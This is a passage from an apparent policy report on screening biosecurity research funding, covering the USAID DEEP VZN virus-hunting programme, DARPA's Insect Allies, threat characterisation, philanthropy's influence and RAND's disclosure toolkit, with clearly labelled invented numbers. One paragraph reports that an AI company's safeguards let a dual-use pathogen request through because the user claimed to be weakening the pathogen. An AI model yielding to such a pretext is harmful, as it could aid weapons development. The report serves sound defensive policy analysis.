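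Universal screening of DNA orders would weaken the third premise, because fewer people could obtain the material. But screening would work against a newly discovered virus only if someone told the companies that it was dangerous.

### What earlier virus hunting had achieved

The defenders' best evidence comes from surveillance. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, Thai scientists identified the new virus in a traveller from Wuhan two days before China announced the cause. They used a broad test for a whole family of viruses, and USAID credits the early identification with helping Thailand limit the outbreak. However, the scientists needed a capable laboratory and a test that could detect a new virus, and neither depends on a ranked list of animal viruses.

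*Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses*, which argues for a proposed worldwide search called the Global Virome Project, also lists faster identification and training for local staff as benefits. *Evolution of pathogen tolerance and emerging infections* says discovery programmes helped scientists isolate and classify the COVID-19 virus quickly, but warns that chance plays a large part in which animal viruses start pandemics. PREDICT did not prevent COVID-19, but that is a harsh test for a programme that had sampled only a tiny share of the viruses in nature.

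DEEP VZN would have sampled a small share too. Even 12,000 new viruses would be about 0.7% of the estimated 1.67 million. USAID chose three virus families known to infect people, so the programme's chance of finding the next pandemic virus was probably higher than 0.7%. USAID left influenza to other projects.

The case that virus discovery helps vaccine development is weaker. Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026), who defend such research, accept in *The value of virological research in wildlife* that it is unlikely to speed up vaccines in the short term. They were responding to an evaluation by Aishani Aatresh and Marc Lipsitch, the latter a contributor to NTI's guidance. Lipsitch and Aatresh (2026) answer in *Reply to Lowen et al., “The value of virological research in wildlife”* that leading supporters had promised help with vaccines, so it is fair to check whether any came. USAID had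 included vaccines in DEEP VZN's stated goal. Both sides agree that cataloguing viruses alone probably has little direct benefit for public health.

Lowen and colleagues put more weight on preventing spillover, the passage of a virus from animals to people. If researchers find a dangerous virus in local bats, residents can take precautions immediately. PREDICT produced a guide to living safely with bats, but by the time USAID issued its call, nobody had evaluated whether the guide changed anyone's behaviour. USAID was also already funding a separate programme, STOP Spillover, to reduce the spread of known viruses from animals, so some of the benefit was available without searching for new viruses.

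Lowen and colleagues also defend discovery as basic research. By comparing many viruses, scientists can find shared features that might make good targets for broad treatments. Esvelt disagrees because, in Said's summary, dangerous mutations can arise in many branches of the viral family tree, mostly regardless of whether existing drugs or vaccines would recognise the virus. If so, knowing which viruses are dangerous would do little to help scientists choose targets for broad treatments.

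*Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics* recommends a cheaper alternative, testing people who work with animals, because a virus's presence in a worker's airways shows that it poses some risk to humans. Testing could still reveal a dangerous virus, but health officials would urgently need to know about it because people would already be exposed.

### A comparison with invented numbers

These numbers are made up to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a natural pandemic from the three virus families has a 20% chance of happening in the next 20 years and would kill 10 million people. The expected toll is two million deaths.

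Better laboratories in the partner countries would reduce that toll by 1%, saving 20,000 lives on average. The published list would include the pandemic virus, or a close relative, 10% of the time. The early warning would then reduce deaths by 10%, which saves another 20,000 lives on average (2 million × 10% × 10%).

Now suppose the list has a 50% chance of correctly identifying at least one virus that could start a pandemic, and that a deliberate release would also kill 10 million people. If the list does identify one, each percentage point of risk that someone releases it adds 50,000 expected deaths (50% × 1% × 10 million).

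| Chance that someone releases a virus identified by the list | Net lives saved by the full programme | Net lives saved by better laboratories alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.4% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.8% | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2% | −60,000 | 20,000 |

The result depends on the chance of misuse. The full programme is better than doing nothing if that chance is below 0.8%. But a funder could also pay for the laboratories without the list, and compared with that option, adding the list is worthwhile only if the chance is below 0.4%.

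Nobody knows how to measure this chance. One reasonable person might guess 0.01%, because very few people want to cause a pandemic and most of them would fail. Another might guess 5%, which is 500 times higher, because 20 years is a long time and biotechnology keeps getting easier to use. Better evidence about the benefits would help less, because even if the list were certain to include the next pandemic virus, adding it would be worthwhile only if the chance of misuse were at most 4%, with the other assumptions unchanged.

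The example leaves out the risk of accidents, which would mainly be a reason not to collect the viruses. It also assumes that the laboratories could do useful work by testing sick people and animals instead of searching for new viruses in wildlife.

### Why USAID stopped

BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite* summarises an investigation by the journalist David Willman. In December 2021 two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID's administrator, Samantha Power, to shut DEEP VZN down. Power eventually told them she would start a review to make sure the programme could manage its risks. In July 2023 USAID quietly told Senate staff that it was ending the programme, and the public found out that September.

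USAID gave two brief explanations for the cancellation. It told The BMJ that the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming". In a statement quoted by DT Next, it said that searching for unknown viruses before they infect people was not a global health security priority "at this time". USAID did not say which risks it meant. It may have been worried about accidents or information hazards, or decided that the money would do more good elsewhere. *US halts virus hunting research program amid concerns over outbreak risks*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that USAID was expanding other work on emerging diseases in dozens of countries, which fits with a decision to spend the money elsewhere.

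Some critics have claimed a larger role in the cancellation. Senator Risch of Idaho said he had placed a hold on all the programme's funding and was glad the administration had "finally listened" (Risch, in *Risch on termination of virus hunting program*). *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns* (Donovan Smith, 2023) also presents the cancellation as following criticism from Risch and others. Risch's hold may well have mattered, but he objected that virus hunting was outside USAID's remit and that the agency could not keep dangerous viruses under control. His safety concern was mainly about escape, whereas Esvelt's was about publication.

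Matheny told The BMJ it "seems likely" that USAID had concluded the risks exceeded the benefits. He knew the dispute well, but he had left the White House a year before the decision, so this was an informed guess. Matheny and Gastfriend approached Power in the same month as Esvelt's testimony, but this does not show that Esvelt persuaded USAID. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that a funder accepted the information-hazard argument.

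### Where a screen could have caught the hazard

The best time to raise the problem was before May 2021, while USAID was still deciding what to ask for. It already had procedures for reviewing a programme at that stage. Its environmental review covered waste, spills, theft and harm to animals, and identified nine climate risks. The review could have included a question about who might use the results.

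A screen could have done less once USAID had issued the call. The selection committee was to score applicants on their technical approach, management and staff. A separate assessment covered their finances, their record and their compliance with various laws, including those on terrorist financing. Neither the scoring nor the assessment covered whether terrorists could use the programme's findings. Applicants also had to explain how they would share their data publicly, so a proposal to withhold the genomes would have failed to meet USAID's main goal.

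Screening each country's work separately could easily have missed the hazard. If the whole programme had a 50% chance of identifying a pandemic virus and the grantee had divided it into 100 equal projects, each project's chance would have been only about 0.7% (1 − 0.5^(1/100)). A reviewer could reasonably have approved every one. No single proposal would have shown the ranking, because it would come from comparing the results of all the projects.

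NTI's rapid screen would probably flag the laboratory work because it involves agents of unknown risk. But a reviewer considering a single proposal would most likely ask for better containment or a more experienced safety officer. Whoever designs the programme has to decide whether anyone should publish a worldwide ranking. They need to consider what the world would know if every project succeeded, and whether other work could provide similar benefits. USAID could have compared DEEP VZN with STOP Spillover, or with a programme that only strengthened laboratories.

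Screening a whole programme is difficult because much of the detail does not exist yet. USAID planned to choose the final countries, sampling sites and methods after making the award. An early reviewer might reject a programme over something the grantee could easily change, or approve one that later becomes more dangerous. A second review can help. USAID had kept the right to approve the annual work plans and the data management plan, so it had an opportunity to reconsider each year.

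USAID cancelled DEEP VZN before it produced its list, but only after nearly two years and after some of the money had been spent. It also said it would stop funding any project specifically aimed at finding and characterising unknown viruses before they reached people, so the decision applied to other grantees too. But the Department of Defense and NIH had also funded virus hunting, and USAID could not make that decision for them.

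## Insect Allies and the suspicion that defensive research can raise

DEEP VZN's critics worried mainly about what terrorists might do with its findings. In 2018 five European researchers worried instead about how other governments would react to Insect Allies, a crop-protection programme funded by the American military. They argued that those governments might take it for weapons development and start programmes of their own. That could happen even if the Americans never meant to harm anyone's crops.

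### What the military wanted from insects

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, announced Insect Allies in October 2016. The program aimed to protect crops already growing in the field, within a single season (DARPA 2016). Insects would carry modified viruses that would give the plants useful traits. Breeders and genetic engineers normally change a crop before farmers plant it, so their methods don't help when an unexpected drought comes later in the season.

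The stated purpose of Insect Allies was both agricultural and defensive. Blake Bextine, who managed the programme, said, "Food security is national security." DARPA's programme page, *Insect Allies*, lists drought, flooding, frost and disease as dangers to American crops, and emphasises threats "introduced by state or non-state actors".

Published figures for the budget differ. Kai Kupferschmidt's news report for *Science*, republished by MR Online, gives $45 million over four years. *A step towards biological warfare with insects?* (2018), a press release from Germany's Max Planck Society, which employed two of the critics, reports that DARPA had distributed $27 million. The lower figure probably covers only the awards made by then.

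The money went to teams at Penn State, Ohio State, the University of Texas and the Boyce Thompson Institute in New York State. By October 2018 they had published no papers from the programme, but Bextine said all four had passed their first milestone, a test with a harmless marker. The programme was due to end with large greenhouse demonstrations and did not include releasing anything into open fields.

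### The criticism in *Science*

In *Agricultural research, or a new bioweapon system?*, published on 4 October 2018, Reeves, Voeneky and colleagues argued that the programme could do little to improve American farming or help in an emergency, and that nobody had properly discussed the practical and regulatory obstacles to using it. Other countries might therefore conclude that the real aim was a weapon and a way to deliver it.

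Derek Caetano-Anollés, one of the five, told Olena in *Questions Raised About DARPA-Funded Crop Program* that they were not accusing DARPA of developing weapons. They mainly worried that other countries might think it was, and would then want a similar programme.

The critics' legal argument concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop biological agents that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" and also covers equipment for delivering them. Silja Voeneky, the law professor among the critics, reasoned that a programme with an implausible peaceful purpose might violate the treaty. Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist who was not involved, thought Insect Allies probably did not, because intent matters and DARPA's declared intent was peaceful. Evans is more convincing on the law, but his answer does little to reassure a foreign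 government, which can only guess at intent from the project.

The critics' strongest technical point, made by lead author Guy Reeves, was that damaging a plant by these means is much easier than protecting it. Fred Gould, an entomologist who had chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on genetically modified food, put the programme's chance of working at "pretty close to zero" because so many biological interactions would have to go right. A weapon would need fewer to go right. If Reeves and Gould were both correct, the programme was more likely to give someone a harmful capability than a useful one, whatever DARPA intended.

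Other scientists found the benefits more plausible. David Relman, the microbiologist who had voted against publishing one of the bird flu papers, thought the technology might help farmers stop a plant virus spreading across the plains (Choi and Borenstein 2018, *Scientists*). He also said the project could play into countries' long-standing fears that enemies would attack their crops. Wayne Curtis, who worked on the programme at Penn State, expected it to produce a great deal of basic science, which he thought outweighed a small risk.

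The critics' publicity campaign carried its own risk. Reeves complained that Insect Allies was largely unknown even among experts, and he and his colleagues publicized it with a website and drawings of "weaponized" insects for journalists to use. Foreign intelligence services probably follow DARPA's announcements anyway, so major rivals are unlikely to have learned anything new from the campaign. But it gave anyone who wanted one a ready-made picture of an American insect weapon. Private letters to DARPA or members of Congress would have avoided this, though they might have achieved nothing.

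### DARPA's reply

Bextine said that DARPA was "producing neither biological weapons nor the means for their delivery". The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Pentagon bugs study stirs bioweapon fears* reports that he also said the purpose was solely peaceful, the agencies responsible for agricultural safety had reviewed the work, and the insects were totally contained. The State Department said the project complied with the treaty, and scientists from the Department of Agriculture took part. DARPA also told Gizmodo Australia that its researchers were free to publish and that the critics had never contacted it.

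The Synergia Foundation's *DARPA's new defensive bioweapon* (2018) describes a later two-page response in which Bextine pointed to regulation, transparency rules and three "kill switches" that every team had to build in so that the system could be shut down. The kill switches would help if insects escaped, but they do not address the critics' main complaint, because a state that wanted a weapon could leave them out.

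James Stack, a plant pathologist who advised the programme, made the best argument for DARPA when he said that a government trying to evade the treaty would hardly have advertised for universities to do the research. He also thought there were many easier ways to cause harm. Voeneky replied that easier methods were irrelevant to whether the treaty allowed this one. Stack and Bextine conceded that someone could misuse the results.

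DARPA appears to have continued the programme. Its web page now describes the work as complete but gives no end date. The first team joined in mid-2017, so a four-year plan would have run until about 2021. There is no public sign that DARPA stopped or redesigned the work because of the criticism, or that anyone has used the method on a farm.

### What another government could see

A foreign analyst in 2018 had a fair amount of public material and could have interpreted nearly all of it in two ways. Even DARPA's publicity was ambiguous. In *The insectophile* (2017), a DARPA podcast episode, Bextine discussed protecting crops from both drought and biological warfare.

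| What outsiders could see | Why it might reassure them | Why it might alarm them |
|---|---|---|
| **The Department of Defense was paying** | DARPA funds speculative work in many fields, and helped develop the Internet | Armed forces seldom pay for ordinary farm research |
| **Insects would carry the viruses** | Insects already spread most plant viruses | Insects can enter fields whose owners never agreed to it |
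| **Universities joined through a public call** | A secret weapons programme would be unlikely to advertise | Open research can supply a secret programme later |
| **All work took place in closed facilities** | The researchers took safety seriously | Outsiders could not watch |
| **DARPA named biological warfare as a threat to crops** | This explains why the military was interested | American planners evidently think attacks on crops are practical |

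A defensive programme was therefore hard to distinguish from an offensive one. Both would have used much the same knowledge, insects and laboratories, and would have differed mainly in the trait that the virus carried. An inspector could check that trait on the day of a visit, but the teams could change it afterwards. Todd Kuiken, a researcher at North Carolina State University who had raised similar concerns in 2017, did not believe the military planned to attack anyone with insects, but he said that military funding would "naturally raise these sorts of questions".

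DARPA could have reduced the ambiguity most easily by having the Department of Agriculture, which already had scientists on the project, run and fund the programme. The science would have been the same, but a foreign government would have had less reason to suspect the armed forces. DARPA might answer that a farming agency would never have taken on something this speculative. That is probably true, but the two agencies could have shared the cost under civilian management.

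Changing the method would have been harder. Voeneky asked why DARPA needed insects when farmers can spray. Farmers control where sprayers go, so sprayers look much less like a weapon against somebody else's fields. Bextine answered that DARPA exists to pursue revolutionary ideas and "would never fund the next generation of aerial spraying technology". That explains why the project appealed to DARPA, but not why crops need insects. A better reason, stated on DARPA's page, is that insects could treat plants quickly without extensive infrastructure. However, large American farms already own or hire spraying equipment, so this advantage would matter least in the country the programme was meant to protect.

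A third possibility was to leave out the insects at first and study only whether a modified virus could help a mature plant. If it could not, DARPA would have had no reason to develop the most alarming part of the program, using insects to spread the virus. If it could, the agency would have had evidence of a peaceful benefit to show the critics.

### How far openness could help

Stack's argument about the public call depends on how likely a weapons programme would be to issue one. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst begins with a 10% suspicion that a programme is a weapons effort, and thinks that 90% of peaceful programmes would issue a public call to universities but only 30% of weapons programmes would. After seeing the call, the analyst should lower the suspicion to about 4% (0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9)).

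A more cynical analyst may think that weapons planners would gladly let universities do the early science in public, and that 80% of them would advertise it. This analyst's suspicion falls only to 9%. Openness reassures people to the extent that they think a guilty party could not risk it, and the more hostile a rival is, the less likely it is to believe that.

Visits, published results and joint projects with foreign scientists would have been harder to fake than an advertisement. They could have shown a rival what the university teams were doing, but not that no classified project was using the same findings or that a later government would not change the policy. Publishing everything would also have made the method available to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

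### The older argument about studying threats

A similar dispute began more than a decade earlier about research much closer to weapons. To prepare for a biological attack, a government has to know which agents an enemy might use and how bad the result would be. Threat characterisation research investigates these questions in the laboratory. The Department of Homeland Security created the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) partly for this work, and by 2004 its plans included a dedicated Biological Threat Characterization Center, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*.

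Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, called such work a critical component of national biodefence. Officials use threat assessments, which rank the dangers, to decide which countermeasures to develop and buy. A ranking based on guesswork can lead them to spend billions on the wrong vaccine. Laboratory research can replace some of the guesses with measurements.

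The botulinum toxin scare of 2013 supports their case, because it ended when laboratory tests showed that existing antitoxins worked. Studying a threat can show that it is smaller than people feared, which can save money and reduce alarm.

The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker replied to Petro and Carus in *Avoiding the Biological Security Dilemma* (2006). He objected that threat characterisation can set off a security dilemma and leave the defenders with more to defend against than before.

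The two sides need not disagree about every project, because Petro and Carus's argument is strongest for threats that already exist and Tucker's is strongest for threats that nobody has yet made. A rival learns little about American ambitions from a test of whether an old antitoxin works against a known toxin. But if a defender creates something new to find out whether an enemy could create it, the defender has made the first example of the threat. A rival that hears about it has reason to ask whether the defender will keep it, and to run the same experiment for its own defense.

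Secrecy deepens suspicion in the harder cases. According to *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019), threat characterisation is controversial because the public knows too little about how officials choose and carry out the research, and because experts' estimates of the harm it could do differ widely. NBACC could publish who approves a project, what kinds of experiment it will never do, and how often reviewers reject a project without listing the threats it studies.

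### Has any state actually responded?

No public evidence shows that any country started or expanded a weapons programme because of Insect Allies. Reeves and colleagues suggested that merely announcing Insect Allies may have motivated others, but they named no country that had reacted. Evans thought a new foreign weapons programme was the most worrying possible result, but a less likely one. He also thought a country such as Iran might use the research as a reason to hold up the treaty meeting that December.

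The closest thing to a reaction came from Russia, which accused the United States, on the day the *Science* article appeared, of running a secret weapons programme at a partly US-funded public health laboratory in Georgia. In *DARPA’s Virus-Carrying Bugs Aren’t Officially Weapons*, The War Zone found no evidence for the charge and suggested that Russia was probably trying to distract from a spying scandal that broke the same day. Russia had not specifically criticised Insect Allies, though The War Zone warned that the programme could become a target for propaganda.

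That episode is poor evidence of a security dilemma, because a government that makes accusations for propaganda may not believe them, and a more open American laboratory would not have stopped it from making them. The episode does show that a rival can exploit an ambiguous project without fearing it, which is a harm in itself.

The lack of reports that any country began a banned programme in response to Insect Allies is also weak evidence that none did. A country that began one would hide both the programme and its reasons, and outsiders might learn of it only decades later, from a defector or an archive.

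Historical cases are better evidence that mistaken beliefs about a rival's biological weapons can keep a programme going. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote after defecting that he and his colleagues had not believed President Nixon when he renounced biological weapons in 1969. They assumed the American programme had only become more secret. During the Second World War, fear of German biological weapons helped drive the British and American programmes, although Germany turned out to have done very little work on them.

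In both cases governments were reacting to weapons they imagined, not to a particular piece of defensive research. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons for wanting the weapons, and a former official's account of his colleagues' beliefs cannot show what would have happened if they had trusted Nixon. So there is reasonable evidence that suspicion can lead a state to arm, but almost none that a defensive project like Insect Allies has caused one to do so. A funder should treat this as a risk that is hard to estimate but fairly easy to reduce.

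### Private donors and the choice of threats

Private foundations rarely run anything like NBACC, but they can influence which threats a government takes seriously. In 2019 the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether "splashy philanthropy" would cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks. By then Open Philanthropy was giving large sums to this small field, mostly because it was concerned about pandemics that could threaten civilisation. Because researchers need grants, they may come to study whatever the largest donor worries about.

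Funders who concentrate on the worst cases can answer that they seem to be filling a gap, because Ruhl estimates that governments spend little on catastrophic events. If the worst pandemics account for most of the expected harm, funding the field's existing priorities would do less good.

This answer is stronger on money than on people. A few million dollars hardly changes a government's health budget, but it can pay a large share of the independent experts who advise that government. If they all depend on the same donor, officials may hear the same opinion from six organisations and mistake it for a consensus. The estimate of expected harm that justifies the focus may also come from people the donor pays. Lentzos's question therefore still applies even if the donor's priorities are reasonable.

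A grant can also contribute to a security dilemma. For example, a foundation might fund a report that urges a defence ministry to investigate engineered diseases. The report would easily pass NTI's rapid screen because it contains no dangerous detail. But it could persuade the ministry to set up a secret laboratory to study weapons that nobody has built, and a neighbouring country may notice and become suspicious. The foundation could instead urge the ministry to supply masks, and it could pay a few specialists who disagree with the foundation to review its priorities.

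### Rivalry with China and suspicion from outside biology

A rival may also judge a biological project by events in another field. On 24 September 2026, as Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, argued in *Trump-Xi Summit* that competition over AI could change what China believes about American biological weapons.

He starts from how little anyone can infer about intent from the use of a tool. Earlier that month, the AI company Anthropic had reported cases in which people misused its models in ways that could support weapons development. To assess what those people intended, it combined technical signs, such as whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, with social ones, such as the user's institution and whether the user was hiding their location. Even so, its safeguards let one request through because the research was dual-use and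 the user said it was meant to weaken a pathogen. Intent will be even harder for a foreign government to judge, because it can't read the user's messages as the company can.

Paxton then draws on Jervis's argument that leaders act on their perception of ambiguous signals more than on objective facts, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Prominent Americans want to keep their country's lead in AI and exclude China from the benefits. Some also say AI has a 10% to 25% chance of ending humanity. China may see exclusion from something so powerful as a threat, whatever reassurances the United States offers, and may start to suspect American intentions in biology as well.

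This could plausibly happen, but Paxton offers no evidence that China has changed its view. He also notes that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable compared with other weapons, which makes it less clear that a worried government would choose them. He hoped the summit would let the two presidents start on the problem, but Jeffrey Prescott (2026) concluded in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that both governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action".

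The right decision for a funder of biology can therefore change even if the project doesn't. A joint American and Chinese study of animal viruses might reassure both governments when relations are calm but alarm one of them when relations are tense, so a funder should consider foreign reactions when it renews a grant as well as when it approves one.

### Screening questions derived from these disputes

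The following questions were drawn up for this report from the disputes over Insect Allies, threat characterisation, philanthropic priorities and the rivalry with China. No funder is known to use them.

| Question | The dispute behind it | What the funder could do about a worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Does a military or intelligence body pay for the work or house it?** | Kuiken's objection to DARPA's role | Find a civilian sponsor or laboratory |
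| **What could a foreign government check without taking anyone's word for it?** | Closed facilities in Insect Allies | Invite foreign scientists, or publish the limits on the work |
| **Would the capability be easier to use for attack than for its stated purpose?** | Reeves's comparison of damaging and protecting plants | Ask for strong evidence of the benefit before paying for the capability |
| **Which feature looks most threatening, and does the peaceful purpose need it?** | Insects or spraying | Remove it, or postpone it until the rest has worked |
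| **Could anyone lawfully and practically use the result as intended?** | The regulatory obstacles to Insect Allies | Have the applicant consult regulators and likely users first |
| **Does the project examine a threat that exists, or create one to see whether it is possible?** | Petro and Carus against Tucker | Support the first kind under supervision, and normally refuse the second |
| **Is the funder's own interest the main reason people regard this threat as urgent?** | Lentzos on philanthropy | Ask an expert who does not depend on the funder |
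| **What else is this rival worried about at the moment?** | Paxton on AI and biological weapons | Consult a regional specialist, and ask again at renewal |
| **How would the funder's own government react if the rival announced the same project?** | All of them | Treat alarm as a reason to redesign the project |

A programme officer could answer most of these questions from the proposal and an hour's reading. The last question is probably the most useful for someone with no training in security, because it requires no knowledge of foreign ministries. An American official who would be troubled by a Chinese army programme to release virus-carrying insects can infer that Insect Allies may trouble other governments.

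The answers should lead grantmakers to change projects more often than to refuse them. A rival can object to almost anything, and Russia's accusation about a public health laboratory shows that some objections have little to do with the work. If every foreign complaint stopped a grant, hostile governments would have a veto over other countries' defences. Finding a civilian sponsor or choosing a less alarming design sacrifices much less than giving up the project, and either change would be worth making even if no rival ever responded.

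## Deciding what to publicise, from the RAND toolkit to the mirror-life warning

After choosing a less alarming design, a funder still has to decide what to say about the project in its call for proposals, grant description or press release. In its guidance, NTI expects grantees to plan their publications, but it gives funders little help with their own. The closest thing to a screen for these decisions comes from RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) provides forms and scores for deciding how much of the Center's own research to publish. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy and released it in October 2025 as a preprint, before peer review.

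### How the RAND toolkit works

Reviewers use the toolkit to look for an "information hazard of concern", meaning information that somebody could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security on a large scale. Atanda and colleagues took the wording from the 2024 US dual-use policy, which the government has since replaced. They did not limit the definition to a list of agents, because RAND also studies newer subjects such as AI in biology. The condition about modification narrows the definition a good deal, since an idea that needs ten more years of research would seem to fall outside it.

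The lead researcher completes a short form, usually in under half an hour, and submits it with the project proposal. On the form, the researcher says whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new example of a known type, or amplify an existing one. If the answer is "no" and management agrees, the researcher can skip the remaining questions about the hazard. If the answer is "yes" or "maybe", the researcher describes the information, the harm it could do, who might cause that harm, and how the team would reduce the risk.

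A longer form follows within eight weeks of the project's start, when the team should know more about what it will find. The researcher completes both forms again before publication, in case the project has turned up something unexpected. Management makes every decision, though in difficult cases it can convene an advisory board of inside and outside experts. RAND is therefore judging its own work, as a funder would be if it reviewed its own announcements.

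Information counts as more hazardous if it is new, if capable people might want to misuse it, or if the harm would be severe. The hazard also depends on whether anyone could prevent the misuse, detect it early or trace the culprit. Reviewers weigh this against whether publication would help people counter the same harm, and what unrelated benefits science or policy would lose without it. Few biologists know much about tracing attackers, so Atanda and colleagues accept "I don't know" as an answer and expect management to look into it.

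The answers produce a likelihood score and an impact score, each from 1 to 5, and a grid uses the two scores to place the project in one of four risk groups. For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 is an intermediate risk. The third column of this table applies the same options to an invented case, in which a foundation learns that current tests would miss certain engineered threats and wants to fund better ones.

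| Risk group | What RAND would do | What the foundation could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Do the research and publish it | Name the weakness in a public call |
| **Intermediate** | Do the research, but publish it without hazardous methods or data | Ask publicly for tests that detect as many threats as possible, without saying what current ones miss |
| **High** | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them | Approach a few laboratories directly |
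| **Critical** | Do not do the research | Do not commission the work |

The grid is least reliable for unlikely but very severe events, the cases that worry biosecurity funders most. RAND borrowed its likelihood scale from American intelligence analysts and merged their two lowest ranges, which together run up to 20%. A 0.01% chance of a pandemic and a 15% chance would both score 1, although the second is 1,500 times as likely. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend estimating expected harm directly for such events. They tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects but do not report the results.

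### Calls, grant descriptions and announcements

Atanda and colleagues include funders among the toolkit's intended users. The forms cover research findings, but a programme officer can ask the same questions about a paragraph in a call for proposals. In the invented case, the intermediate option looks best. Applicants can propose broad tests without knowing about the weakness, and the foundation can tell shortlisted applicants more if they need it. Approaching laboratories directly keeps the weakness more secret but limits the foundation to people it already knows. One expert whom RAND consulted also warned that information is very hard to control once it has been shared with a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

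Funders give grant descriptions less attention than calls for proposals, because they often write the descriptions after the decision and post them automatically. Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a 2024 grant for discussions among scientists of "the potential threat from mirror bacteria". That wording is harmless now that the danger has been widely reported. If a funder had posted it in 2022, when a few scientists were still checking privately whether the danger was real, anyone browsing the database would have learned where to look. "Discussions of emerging biological risks" would have been accurate and revealed much less.

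Attention hazards are most likely in announcements, because funders write them to attract notice. A press officer who wants coverage will naturally ask the grantee for the most frightening example. The funder could have someone who did not write the announcement check it against RAND's first question, which is whether it amplifies an existing hazard. It could also publish anonymised totals, as Atanda and colleagues suggest institutions do. Reporting that reviewers changed four of 300 grant descriptions, for example, would show that the funder screens them without revealing anything about the four.

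### Guidance for people new to the field

Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guidance for a different situation, a reading group of newcomers who might start inventing weapons out of curiosity. They tell participants not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm, to use well-known historical examples, and to focus on protections that work against many threats. They also advise participants to consult others before acting, even before publishing a blog post, to guard against the unilateralist's curse.

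Much of the guidance is about how specific to be, and a funder could apply the same distinctions to its own publications. A group can safely discuss the fact that some companies fail to check orders for dangerous DNA, because this is widely known, but a list of those companies would be an information hazard. Participants can also imagine a respiratory virus that kills 99% of the people it infects, as long as they do not speculate about its biology. A funder needs no more detail than that to explain why it supports better masks.

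Bakerlee and Alexanian also suggest ways to interrupt a conversation that is becoming dangerous. Changing the subject without explaining why is sometimes better than objecting, because an explicit objection shows everyone that the last remark was important. A funder has the same problem when it asks a grantee to remove a sentence from a web page that people have already read.

### The cost of early disclosure

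In Bakerlee and Alexanian's numerical example, a weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over 30 years. Publicising it now instead of in ten years raises the total risk by 2.5%, because people face it for 30 years instead of 20. If the chance of a biological catastrophe over the period were 10%, early disclosure would raise it to 10.25%.

The result depends heavily on how long the secret would have lasted. If the design would have come out in two years anyway, early disclosure adds two years to 28 and raises total risk by less than 0.4%. If it would have stayed secret for 20 years, total risk rises by 10%. Bakerlee and Alexanian think people underestimate how long ideas can take to appear. Darwin had worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace, and it seemed obvious to Thomas Huxley once he heard it.

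Their example leaves out any benefit from disclosure. Suppose defenders need five years after learning of the design to build a defence that halves the risk. The next table uses this invented figure to count years of exposure over 30 years. A year at half the public risk, meaning the risk after publication but before any defence, counts as half a year. The last column assumes that some attackers already know the design, and that the risk while it is secret is 80% of the public risk.

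| Choice | Years of exposure if no attacker knows the design | Years of exposure if some attackers do |
|---|---|---|
| **Say nothing until others discover it** | 12.5 | 20.5 |
| **Tell only the people building the defence** | 10 | 16 |
| **Publish now** | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Publishing is the worst choice if the people likely to misuse the information don't already have it, and silence is the worst if they do. Whether they have it matters most, but is very hard for a foundation to find out. Telling only the defenders is the best choice in both cases, provided they don't leak the information and the funder knows who they are. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept this kind of limited disclosure, but add that weaknesses in biology are often much harder to fix than weaknesses in software. Telling defenders achieves little if no defence is possible.

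### The case against secrecy

Secrecy also prevents people from correcting mistakes, as it did for a time with the supposedly untreatable botulinum toxin. If a funder wrongly refuses a project for secret reasons, it may never find out, because nobody outside can challenge those reasons.

Keeping a threat quiet can also slow defences, since money and volunteers go to problems people have heard of. Bakerlee and Alexanian answer that the best defences against a specific threat are often the ones everybody should be building anyway. This is convincing where masks and air cleaning would help, but less so for a threat that broad protection would not stop.

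The third objection is about who decides. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask newcomers to consult senior people, and suggest contacting Bakerlee or Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists both as staff, along with Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge checklist. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also helped pay for the RAND toolkit. If this small group misjudged a threat, much of the field might repeat the mistake, and a young researcher hoping for a grant would have a reason not to argue. The guidance allows anonymous contact, and names Alexanian as an alternative because she is not a grantmaker in the field. These precautions are useful, but they don't replace a reviewer with no connection to the funder.

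Bakerlee and Alexanian reply "Agreed, it's awful" to the complaint that such caution stunts people's thinking, but they defend it as a default for beginners and expect experienced people to handle more. They also distrust the compromise of sharing information only within a small, trusted circle, because governments have vetted people who later turned out to be spies. Secrecy is easier to justify if it has an end date and somebody uses the time to find out whether the fear is correct. The scientists who worried about mirror life did roughly this.

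### How funders came to support mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life almost always uses only one form of each, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away.

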